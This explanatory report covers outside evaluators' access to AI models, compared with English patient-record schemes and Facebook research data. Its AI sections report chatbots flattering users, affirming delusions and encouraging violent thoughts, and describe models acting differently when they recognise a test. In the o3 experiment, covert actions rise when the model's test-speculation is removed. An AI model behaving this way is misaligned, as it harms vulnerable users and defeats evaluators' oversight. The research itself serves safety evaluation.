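# Outside researchers' access to AI models and data for evaluation

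## What outside evaluators need and why companies hold it back

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable AI models and run them on their own servers. Anyone can use the released models, but outsiders usually cannot examine a model's inner workings, its training data, or other people's conversations with it. The company that builds a model and controls access to it is called its developer, or lab. An outside evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer's staff that tests a model or examines the developer's safety practices. How much evaluators can learn depends partly on their skill, but mostly on what the developer gives them access to.

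How much access outside evaluators need depends on the question they are studying. One question that became urgent in 2025 is whether chatbots reinforce delusions in vulnerable users. News reports that year described people who, over long conversations with ChatGPT and similar products, came to believe they had uncovered hidden truths or woken a conscious machine. Some were hospitalized, and a few died by suicide.

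### One question, several kinds of evidence

Outside evaluators can do some of their work with only a paid account. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 28 conversations of 20 turns each in ChatGPT's chat window and another 28 through the API, the interface that programmers use. Another language model played a user sliding into mania or conspiracy thinking, and research assistants graded every reply. In the chat window, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn (flattery, escalation, agreement with delusions, harmful advice) as the newer ChatGPT-5. Through the API, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour as in the chat window, and it pointed the user to outside help one-fortieth as often. Between August and October 2025, the API version of ChatGPT-5 went from roughly ten times more bad behaviour than good to the opposite,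 although its name stayed the same.

An outsider with an account can show that a product behaves badly and tell which version is worse, at least for the week of the test. But these tests used a simulated user, and 20 turns is a short conversation.

Evaluators need real conversations to study what happens when people use chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained some without any company's help for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Nineteen people who reported psychological harm, or their families, provided logs containing 391,562 messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In about a fifth, the chatbot presented itself as sentient. About one time in three, it responded to a user's violent thoughts by encouraging them. The sample cannot be used to estimate how often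 chatbot conversations cause harm, because it includes only people who reported harm.

In a follow-up, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed excerpts from 18 of these users' conversations to newer models. Every model still showed some of the behaviours, and long histories made several of the behaviours worse. With 350 extra messages of context, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The researchers also ran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, on the same excerpts. It scored 50.3% on delusional behaviour, compared with 86.2% in the original logs. Part of that gap comes from selecting the worst conversations. Part may come from what a replay leaves out, such as ChatGPT's hidden instructions and its memory of earlier chats, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

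Only the company can count across all its users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users its chief executive reported the month it was published. OpenAI wrote the definitions, did the counting and warned that the estimate might change materially. Nobody outside the company can repeat the count, and it doesn't show whether the chatbot worsened anyone's symptoms or was just used by people who already had them.

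To understand why a model slides into this behaviour, researchers need to examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play hundreds of characters and recorded the activations. They subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary, helpful manner. The result is a direction, v, and a reply's position along v measures how far the model has moved from that manner. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to their ordinary manner when discussing coding but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in talk about AI consciousness.

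The same measurement supplies a remedy. At each step the researchers replaced the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along v and τ is a floor. If the component falls below the floor, the formula lifts it back to τ; otherwise nothing changes. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B had assured a user whose family was worried that they were "touching the edges of something real". With the cap in place, the model stopped feeding the delusion. None of this is possible from a chat window. Three of the five authors work at Anthropic, yet the study covers only open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and none of the three was a frontier model. Whether the commercial chatbots drift in the same way is still a guess on this evidence.

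Evaluators also need information from a company's own records, which even a complete copy of the model would not reveal. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable replies. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but trial users liked it, and the company launched it.

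### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts these kinds of evidence by the access they require. The last column below applies those access levels to the delusion question.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more | Whether a given conversation draws a harmful reply |
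| Grey-box | Sees some internals, such as output probabilities or some activations | How close the model came to a harmful reply it did not give |
| White-box | Can examine weights, activations and architecture in full | Which internal process drives the behaviour |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, internal test results, documents and staff | How often users meet the behaviour, what the developer knew, and why it released the model |

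Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds rather than a level above them. A developer could share its logs and withhold the model weights, or do the reverse.

White-box access, which lets an evaluator inspect a model's internals, matters most for showing that a failure is absent. An evaluator with black-box access can collect examples of sycophancy, but finding none proves little because there are so many possible prompts. Casper and colleagues describe a hypothetical test of whether a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internals whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence than any number of transcripts that show no pandering. They concede that the tools for such tests are imperfect.

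In 2023 this seemed less pressing. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers. They found that sending prompts and reading replies was enough for many evaluations of the time, though their interviewees doubted that this would last. The paper proposed "research APIs" that would give trusted outsiders the least access their work required. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) still defends this kind of black-box access as the necessary minimum, arguing that its results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. The reversal that Kirgis and colleagues recorded suggests that the match holds only for the interface tested, on the day of the test. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the NTIA, a US government agency, took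 the sensible position that access should depend on the question being studied. Inputs and outputs may be enough to detect unlawful discrimination, for instance, but commenters told the agency that judging what a malicious user could do with a model may take much more.

### Models that recognise tests

All black-box testing relies on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell the two apart and adjust its behaviour, undermines that assumption. This problem is central to the argument of *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research, a firm that specialises in testing models for deception, wrote with the auditing group AVERI.

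The best evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test comes from an experiment on OpenAI's o3, in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning. When they removed passages where o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators cannot rely on written reasoning to detect this awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

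Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators get the model's raw reasoning, its activations, the ability to retrain it, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks that they be able to suppress a model's awareness of tests wherever the developer can, and that they get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

Apollo Research runs such evaluations and would gain from wider access, but the o3 result is hard to dismiss because the edits moved behaviour in both directions. The case for access to activations is somewhat weaker, because a probe can misread what a model represents and there is no independent record to check it against. Still, when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in two models, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat, so the signals are probably more than noise.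 Test awareness may also affect tests for delusion. Moore and colleagues warn that models could have recognised the test from the fictional names put into the transcripts to protect users.

### Product questions and capability questions

The delusion question is a product question, meaning that it concerns how a released AI product behaves with its users and affects them. The evidence for a product question mostly appears after release, in users' conversations, and goes out of date with each update. A capability question concerns what a model could do in a test, such as break into a network or help someone make a biological weapon. To answer a capability question, an evaluator wants the model before release, preferably without its safeguards.

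Apollo Research's list suits evaluating capabilities and hidden intentions. It doesn't include user conversations, so an evaluator could receive everything on it and still not know how many people a chatbot had harmed. Kirgis and colleagues complain that capability tests have attracted heavy investment while the social effects of long personal conversations have not. OpenAI's account of its own reviews in spring 2025 supports their complaint, since the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company has since added emotional reliance to its standard tests.

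### Why developers refuse

Of the companies' reasons for withholding data, user privacy is the one the public most clearly shares. People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, affairs and illnesses, and removing names is not enough to hide who they are. For *DelusionEval*, software removed identifiers and eight researchers then checked the excerpts by hand. The team judged that longer transcripts could not be made reliably anonymous, and withheld them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a study of 185 reports, also withholds what people wrote, to protect their privacy. These researchers have no product to defend, so their caution is good evidence that the worry is real. But privacy does not justify withholding totals or internal test results that identify nobody.

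The public also has reason to fear theft of the weights. A thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring and undo most of its safety training by retraining it on a small number of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which outsiders can analyze the weights without removing them from the developer's servers. They also suspect that staff who leave for competitors may be a greater source of leaks than auditors.

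Companies protect trade secrets mostly for their own benefit. An evaluator who works for several developers might reveal one developer's methods to another, even unintentionally. Part of this secrecy also serves a public purpose, because export controls can bar foreign nationals from seeing some technical information.

Outside evaluation also takes up staff time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have computing power, technical support, interviews with staff and prompt answers to follow-up questions. Providing these takes engineers away from other work. This hurts the company, but it hurts other people only if the engineers would otherwise be making the product safer.

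Developers face legal risks both from sharing data and from what researchers find. Handing over conversations may break privacy law, and users would not want their conversations shared. Findings can also become evidence in court. Seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 included allegations of delusions and suicide, and a month later 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards. An outside study showing that ChatGPT deepened delusions would help the plaintiffs. Company lawyers probably take this into account, although the chance of uncovering such harm is also why the public would want the study.

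### Who wants to know what

Developers want to learn about flaws privately and early enough to fix them, and they want a credible outsider to vouch for the result. Regulators want to know whether a company's claims are true and whether it obeys the law, and they want findings they can act on and compare across companies. Users and parents want to know whether the product is safe for them and how many people it has hurt.

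These interests conflict especially over publication. If a regulator can punish a developer for what an evaluator finds, the developer has a motive to keep evaluators away, unless the law requires access, as parts of European law now do. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators, and redacted versions to everyone else. That protects secrets, but the public must then trust whoever does the redacting. The public's own interests can also conflict. Users whose conversations contain the evidence may not want strangers to read them, even to protect others. The thumbs-up episode also showed that what users like can differ from what is good for them, so a developer may sincerely believe it is serving its users while measuring the wrong thing.

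At present, Brundage and colleagues write, developers usually grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A reader who wants to judge a finding therefore needs to know five things about the arrangement behind it:

1. What did the holder of the model or data open?
2. Who set the questions?
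3. Who could refuse?
4. Who controlled publication?
5. What followed if a party broke the terms?

The same five points apply to patient records in England, social media data, the evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, and the donated chat logs. In the chat log study, users could choose whether to give the researchers access to their own conversations, and OpenAI could not block that access. The researchers chose the questions and decided what to publish, while a university ethics board oversaw the study and could stop it. Relying on donations gave the researchers this independence but limited them to 19 people, all of whom had come forward because of harm.

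## Patient records in England: analysing data without handing it over

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for much longer, because their best evidence is in records of what patients told their doctors in confidence. English hospitals and charities have often given researchers copies of these records. More recently, researchers have begun sending their analyses to be run where the records are kept instead.

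### The Royal Free and DeepMind

On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in London, agreed to let DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, process partial records of about 1.6 million patients, according to National Law Review's *ICO Rules UK Hospital-DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply* (2017). The stated purpose was to test a system for detecting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and alerting staff.

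In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospital had failed to comply with the law. The hospital had not adequately told patients about the test, according to the Commissioner's announcement (WiredGov, *Royal Free*, 2017), and could not show that testing one app required 1.6 million records. Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital-DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law* adds that the agreement did too little to limit DeepMind to the minimum data and a fixed purpose. Patients had a legal right to object, but few could use it without knowing about the test.

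The hospital had to sign an undertaking to change its practices. IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law* explains that an independent review found DeepMind had not broken the law, because it was a "processor" handling data for the hospital rather than the "controller" responsible for it. The hospital and the company decided together what the data would be used for, but only the hospital was held responsible for the result. Publication was barely a consideration, since the aim was a working alert system rather than a study.

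### Sending the analysis to the records

OpenSAFELY, which a University of Oxford team built in 2020 for COVID-19 research, avoids handing over patient records. It is a trusted research environment, a secured computer system in which approved researchers analyse sensitive records and take out only checked results. In most such systems, researchers work directly with the real records. OpenSAFELY doesn't give them that direct access, because its designers don't think removing names protects patients very well. They warn that a snoop with a full set of NHS records could find a celebrity's entire medical history by searching for details already in the press.

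Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people with severe asthma were more likely to die of COVID-19. On their own computer, they write code that describes the patients and the information they need. The software then generates dummy data, made up at random but with the same structure as the real records, and the researcher uses it to write and debug the analysis.

Once the code works, the researcher submits it. It then runs automatically on the real records in the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two largest companies that store records for England's general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). A public website logs every run, including who requested it and what it did. Researchers may keep their code private while they develop an analysis, but they must publish it with the results or within 12 months of running it on real records, whichever comes first.

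The results, mostly tables and graphs, appear in a secure viewing area. To take any of them out, the researcher checks them for identifying details and fills in a form explaining each file. Two output checkers, who cannot see the raw records either, then approve the file, ask for changes or reject it. Both must approve a file before it can be released. The checkers have to pass an exam, and they deal with most requests in under seven days, according to *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) by the Bennett Institute, the Oxford unit that runs the project.

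### How two harmless totals expose one person

A checker can easily spot a table with a single patient in one of its cells. A differencing attack, which subtracts one large total from another, is harder to notice.

Say a researcher asks how many patients at one GP practice have a diagnosis of depression, and the answer is 128. They ask again, this time leaving out anyone born in March 1961 who has had a heart transplant, and the answer is 127. If the researcher knows that exactly one patient at the practice fits that description, a neighbour, then the subtraction reveals that the neighbour has depression. In general, for a group S and a person p in it,

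count(S) − count(S without p) = 1 if p has the diagnosis, and 0 if not.

One defence is to suppress small counts, for example all those below 8. This blocks the direct question of how many transplant patients born in March 1961 have depression. But 128 and 127 are both far above the limit, so the attack still works. Suppression can also fail within a single table. If a table gives a total of 134 and shows 128 for one of two groups, the hidden figure must be 6.

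Rounding to the nearest 10 turns both 128 and 127 into 130, which hides the difference. Rounding to the nearest 5 would not have hidden it, because 128 becomes 130 and 127 becomes 125. The attacker knows that the true counts can differ by at most one, so any gap between the rounded figures reveals that the true counts differ. Rounding to 10 has the same weakness for other pairs, such as 125 and 124, which become 130 and 120. Coarser rounding reduces the number of exposed pairs of neighbouring numbers from one in five to one in ten, but never to zero. Checkers therefore also need to consider how each query relates to others, including those approved months earlier. Some data holders add random noise instead, often to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result.

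These protections barely affect national totals, but in small groups they can hide what the researcher was looking for. A side effect seen in six patients is left out of the table. Rounding to the nearest 10 makes a rise from 14 cases to 15 look like a doubling, from 10 to 20. Studies of rare diseases and small minorities are affected most.

### Who decides, and who speaks for patients

Researchers propose their own questions to OpenSAFELY, but they need ethics approval and must show a likely public benefit. NHS England, the public body that runs England's health service, then approves or refuses each project. Projects for planning health services or public health also need the agreement of the health ministry and a joint committee of two doctors' bodies, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs, according to NHS England's *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service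 Pilot Directions*.

GP practices have less freedom to refuse. A legal notice requires them to open their coded records to the service, as LMC's *OpenSAFELY data extraction* explains. Each practice still has to activate the service, and more than 80% had agreed to do so by January 2026, according to board notes from OpenSAFELY (2026). Patients can keep their records out of every study in the new service by opting out through their GP. A separate national opt-out applies only to some studies.

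Patients' trust matters here because three million people opted out of research after earlier attempts to collect health data centrally, according to the Bennett Institute (2025). OpenSAFELY has a standing group of "digital critical friends" from the public. In September 2026, the Bennett Institute's *Creating a new patient and public involvement (PPI) group* (2026) introduced another, made up of people who have used NHS talking therapies. The privacy campaigners medConfidential sit on OpenSAFELY's software oversight group alongside the doctors' bodies, according to its minutes (OpenSAFELY, 2025). All of these groups are advisory, and NHS England still makes the decision.

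Researchers write up their own findings, but the doctors' bodies made it a condition of their support that a GP give feedback on each final paper or report, according to OpenSAFELY's *The Clinical DATAPAST function*. The government's directions, printed in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, also call on NHS England to publish the code, the purpose and the lead analyst's name for every query. That makes an unwelcome result harder to hide, because outsiders can see that someone ran the analysis. A researcher who goes beyond the approved project breaks a data access agreement and possibly the law, but has no copy of the records to leak.

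By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used the platform for more than 200 projects, according to OpenSAFELY (2026). The first study, published in *Nature*, covered about 17 million adults. The Bennett Institute's *What is OpenSAFELY* (2020) describes it as the world's largest analysis of COVID-19 risk factors. The study found that Black and South Asian people were more likely than white people to die of the disease, even after allowing for other illnesses and poverty.

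Until February 2026 the service accepted only questions about COVID-19. It now takes applications on any health topic, under a pilot that runs until 31 March 2027 unless ministers extend it. However, by January 2026 researchers had temporarily lost access to the records that Optum stores, because Optum and NHS England had not agreed on funding.

### UK Biobank and the Five Safes

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, relied much more on trust. From 2012 it let approved researchers download records with the names removed, under a contract that required them to delete the files when they finished. In 2024 it moved most new projects to a cloud platform. Researchers were not supposed to download participants' records from the platform, but they could download files of results, and nobody checked what those files contained.

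In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity traced three listings to research projects at Chinese hospitals (UK Biobank, 2026). In two cases, the hospitals' lead researchers said that someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. It banned the institutions and, at the government's request, shut the platform to all researchers worldwide.

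UK Biobank and OpenSAFELY both claim to follow the Five Safes, a set of tests that grew out of a model Britain's statistics office published in 2003, but they apply the tests very differently.

| Test | What it asks | OpenSAFELY | UK Biobank before the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | NHS England approves each project | An access committee approves health research in the public interest |
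| Safe people | Can these researchers be trusted? | Checks and compulsory training | Vetting of researchers |
| Safe data | How easily could the data identify someone? | No names, and researchers write code on dummy data | No names or other direct identifiers |
| Safe settings | Does the place of work prevent misuse? | Code runs where the records already are | A contract, and later a cloud platform without an output check |
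| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | Two people check every release | Staff review researchers' publications |

medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* points out that UK Biobank had reworded the last two tests. The official version of "safe outputs" requires someone to screen results so that they reveal nobody's identity. Reviewing publications is a poor substitute, because a researcher can export the records without publishing anything.

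About 1,500 institutions had permission to download UK Biobank data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it. UK Biobank can ban institutions and has a right to audit them, but it cannot recall a copy. It did not check every output by hand because of the cost, estimating that this would take more than 80 full-time staff. OpenSAFELY's careful checking may depend partly on having far fewer users.

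UK Biobank stresses that the stolen data contained no names. A month before the sale, however, a reporter had found one volunteer's hospital diagnoses in data that researchers had accidentally posted online. The reporter needed only the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of one major operation, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. The volunteer had supplied those details willingly, but a relative or colleague might well know them too.

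medConfidential also complains that the charity's review left out more than 500 earlier exposures of data online and interviewed only nine people, seven of them executives. Other researchers defended the review; one quoted by the Science Media Centre praised it for examining the whole chain of events. It was frank about the missing output check and the undeleted copies. Still, this was a committee of UK Biobank's own board, with the charity's top lawyer as secretary. By mid-November the platform had passed an independent security check but was still awaiting official approval to reopen in stages, as Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported.

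### How far the parallel with AI goes

Some of this would transfer easily to AI companies. For example, OpenAI has counted users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Under an arrangement like OpenSAFELY's, an outside evaluator could write a different definition of those signs, test it on invented conversations and have OpenAI run it on the real ones. This would be a remote query, in which the data's owner runs the analysis and the outsider receives only the answer. The non-profit OpenMined has tried remote queries on AI systems. Rounding would not make a count in the hundreds of thousands any less useful.

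Conversations are harder to analyse this way than medical records. OpenSAFELY's new service covers only structured, coded entries, whereas a chat log is almost all free text. The evaluator would need software to classify the conversations and could not easily check its accuracy without reading some of them. This method is even less suited to testing what a model can do, since evaluators usually choose their next prompt after seeing the last reply. A checker also could not approve a trained model in the same way as a table. UK Biobank's review warned that someone might prompt a model trained on participants' records into reproducing them.

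The bigger difference is that TPP and Optum store patients' records but a public body decides which studies may use them. An AI developer, by contrast, holds the conversations, decides who may study them and has a product to protect. If it also checked the outputs, it could block an embarrassing result by calling it a privacy risk. A public log like OpenSAFELY's would at least show that an evaluator had run the query and that the developer had not released the result.

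Public gatekeepers also have their own interests. NHS England may have to approve studies that show its services in a bad light. Governments can also change the terms after people have handed over their data. In February 2026 ministers approved the use of GP data by UK Biobank's researchers (Digital Health, *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research*, 2026). The volunteers had consented to share their health data, but medConfidential's *The Biobank Direction* (2025) objects that the plan draws on a dataset that patients had been promised was only for the pandemic. In the essay *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026), Ali, a trainee GP, warns of a proposal to shift control over the records from doctors to politicians.

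## Social media data: Facebook's voluntary projects and the European legal right

England's health service decides who may study the patient records that private companies store. Social media companies have mostly decided for themselves who may study their data, even when the research could embarrass them. Facebook tried twice to give outside academics more independence, first through a commission of professors and then in a joint study of the 2020 US election. The European Union has since given researchers a legal right to request such data, and that right will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

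### Social Science One

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. The scandal gave Facebook reason both to let independent researchers study its effect on elections and to be wary of giving academics data. The company discussed such research with Gary King, a Harvard political scientist. King told The Harvard Crimson that the first idea was noble but could not work, because he was an independent academic.

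King then designed an alternative with Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford. *A New Model for Industry-Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) splits the work between two groups. A commission of senior academics would see all the company's relevant information and systems. Its members would sign confidentiality agreements and give up the right to publish from what they saw. They would use what they learned to choose topics and decide which data to request. Other academics would then apply for the data through ordinary peer review, with funding from charitable foundations, and could publish without Facebook's approval.

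Facebook announced the project on 9 April 2018, the day before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, first testified to Congress about the scandal. The project later took the name Social Science One. King and Persily chaired the commission, a role that Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ* compares to editing a scholarly journal.

Outsiders rarely know what data a company holds, so they don't know what to ask for, and people who do know are usually not free to publish. The design addressed this problem, but the commission had no power to make Facebook hand anything over.

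The first dataset was supposed to show how people shared and read web links on Facebook. King and Persily expected the release to take about two months, but it took twenty. Europe's new privacy law, the GDPR, came into force in May 2018, and Facebook wanted to avoid another scandal like Cambridge Analytica. It decided that it had to add random noise to the figures as well as remove names. In summer 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw if the data did not arrive by the end of September. Researchers received a first set of links that autumn, after a delay of almost a year that had upset the founders, according to Poynter (2019).

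The full release followed in February 2020. King and Persily announced that it contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links, distilled from about a billion gigabytes of raw data. It covered every link that users had shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. For each link, researchers could see roughly how many people had viewed, clicked, shared or liked it, broken down by traits such as country, age group and gender. Facebook also sorted American users by political leaning, which it inferred from the pages they followed. A later version, described in Social Science One's *Request for Proposals*, extended the data to February 2021 and about 57 million links.

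### How differential privacy works

Facebook added the noise to satisfy differential privacy, the limit on any one person's influence over published results that computer scientists introduced in 2006. Formally, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

for every set of results S and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in only one person's data. The symbols mean the following:

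- D and D′ are the two datasets, for example all Facebook users and all Facebook users except one.
- M is whatever turns a dataset into a published result, including the step that adds noise.
- S is any group of possible results, such as "a count above 100".
- Pr is the probability of getting a result in that group, given the randomness of the noise.
- ε (epsilon) limits how much one person can change that probability. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. If ε is 0, the person makes no difference, but then the results contain no information about anyone.
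- δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for the limit to fail, often less than one in a million.

If ε is 0.5 and δ is 0, adding or removing one person can make any published result at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. An attacker who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that person is in the data, whatever else the attacker knows.

The standard way to achieve this for a simple count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε, which here is 2. Its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8.

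Noise of this size hardly matters for a link that 10,000 people clicked, because the published figure will be within 10 of the true count, or 0.1%, more than 99% of the time. If only 5 people clicked the link, the typical error is more than half the count, and the published figure will be negative about one time in 25.

The same noise would defeat the differencing attack on patient records, which compared counts of 128 and 127. With separate noise in each count, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 4, which hides a true difference of 1. Unlike rounding, this works for every pair of numbers.

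This protection weakens with repeated queries, however. If the attacker could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, the standard deviation would shrink to 0.28 and the attacker could detect the difference. The ε values of successive queries add up, so a data holder has to set a limit on the total, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when researchers have used it up. The data holder therefore also decides how many questions outsiders can ask.

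Facebook used normally distributed noise instead of Laplace noise, which is why it needed a δ above zero. The effect on researchers was similar. They could study popular links in large countries well, but figures for a little-read link, or for one age group in a small country, could be mostly noise.

The blog Political Data Science (2020) called the initiative a systemic failure and accused Facebook of using privacy as an excuse. The noise added to the dataset protected the people who clicked on links, who might be identifiable if, for example, only one woman over 65 in Luxembourg had opened a link about a rare disease. The blog misunderstood this purpose when it compared the release, which listed every link in full, to a census with added noise that still included everyone's name and address. It had a better point about who made the decision, since Facebook's interest in protecting users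 coincided with its interest in limiting scrutiny.

Facebook also left out links with 100 or fewer public shares, and this cruder protection seems to have distorted some research more than the noise did. Jennifer Allen and colleagues compared the dataset with a smaller but representative sample, and estimated in their original 2021 analysis that the cut-off could inflate the share of fake news by as much as four times. People publicly share news, fake or real, more than they share shopping pages, for example, so a dataset of widely shared links contains too much news of both kinds.

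### The missing half of America

A more serious flaw became known in September 2021. Facebook had left out American users with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of its users in the country. By then, researchers had been publishing studies based on the data for about two years.

Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the problem by comparing the dataset with a report on popular posts that Facebook had published in August. The company apologised by email and on a call with 47 people (Parisi, 2021, *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*). It blamed a technical error. The omission came three years after Zuckerberg promoted the plan to share data (Alba, 2021, *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*).

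This error did far more damage than the privacy noise. Researchers knew roughly how much noise Facebook had added and could allow for it, and random errors mostly cancel out in large totals. But they did not know that the data left out half the users, who were less politically engaged than the rest. Studies of American users had therefore covered only the more engaged half and probably overstated the country's interest in political content.

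Some researchers could correct their work, including Allen and colleagues (2021), who re-ran their analysis on corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* and got results that matched Facebook's own. But they depended on Facebook for both the original data and the correction. Nobody outside the company could compare the release with the raw records, and Giglietto spotted the mistake only because Facebook had happened to publish something else.

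Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, had already argued that a third party between companies and academics made sense for highly sensitive data about individuals but might not suit every kind of data. A commission can choose good researchers and protect their right to publish, but the missing users suggest that it also needs someone with access to the raw data to check that the company has sent what it promised.

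### The 2020 election study

For its next project, Facebook let academics design experiments on the platform itself. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 outside researchers, who worked with staff at the company (renamed Meta in 2021) to study the 2020 US election. According to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, the academics and Meta chose the research questions and designed the studies together, and Meta employees ran the analyses on raw user data. The team planned 16 papers.

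The researchers registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to drop an unwelcome result. The academic leaders had the final say over the text of the papers. Meta could ask for changes to protect privacy or meet its legal obligations, but it had agreed not to block findings it disliked. The company paid the costs of the research but did not pay the academics, who had "full operational and intellectual independence", according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

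The experiments changed what consenting users saw, or paid them to stay away, and then compared them with users whose accounts had not changed.

| Change | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first instead of the usual algorithm, for three months | 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users | Less time on the platforms and more political and untrustworthy content, but no significant change in polarization |
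| About a third less content from like-minded sources, for three months | 23,377 Facebook users | No measurable change in polarization or extreme views |
| Account switched off for six weeks | 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users | Less political participation, mainly online |
| No political advertising for six weeks | 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users | No detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, donations or turnout |

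In another experiment, the team removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Polarization did not fall, and people knew less about politics afterward. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) similarly found that people who left Facebook knew less about general news, although they may also have believed less online misinformation. A separate, non-experimental analysis of 208 million American users found that conservatives and liberals saw very different political news, and that most of the misinformation circulated within one part of the conservative audience.

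These experiments are much better than any that outsiders could have run alone, because a researcher with an ordinary account cannot reorder the feeds of 20,000 people. But they show only what happens when a few thousand people's feeds change for some weeks while everyone else's stay the same. If Facebook's algorithm had changed how politicians campaign or what newspapers publish, people in both groups would have felt the effect, and the comparison would have missed it. The experiments were also too short to undo the effects of years of use.

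Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project from inside as an unpaid independent rapporteur. He judged the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy. He also thought Meta had mostly kept its promises, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*. Yet he concluded that the project should not be a model for others. In a *Science* essay, which he discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he wrote that the research was independent, but that it was "independence by permission".

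He was mainly concerned with how the questions arose. Meta's staff knew what data existed, what was feasible and how long the work would take. The academics could choose among options, but Meta's staff framed many of them, and the academics might not have known what else to ask for. Social Science One's commission was supposed to solve this problem by letting some academics see everything, but in the election study nobody outside Meta could.

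In September 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged the newest-posts-first experiment in a letter to *Science*. They pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its usual algorithm around the 2020 election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes affected the comparison group, the users who kept the usual feed, so the experiment had tested newest-first feeds against an unusually cautious algorithm. A reader could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation.

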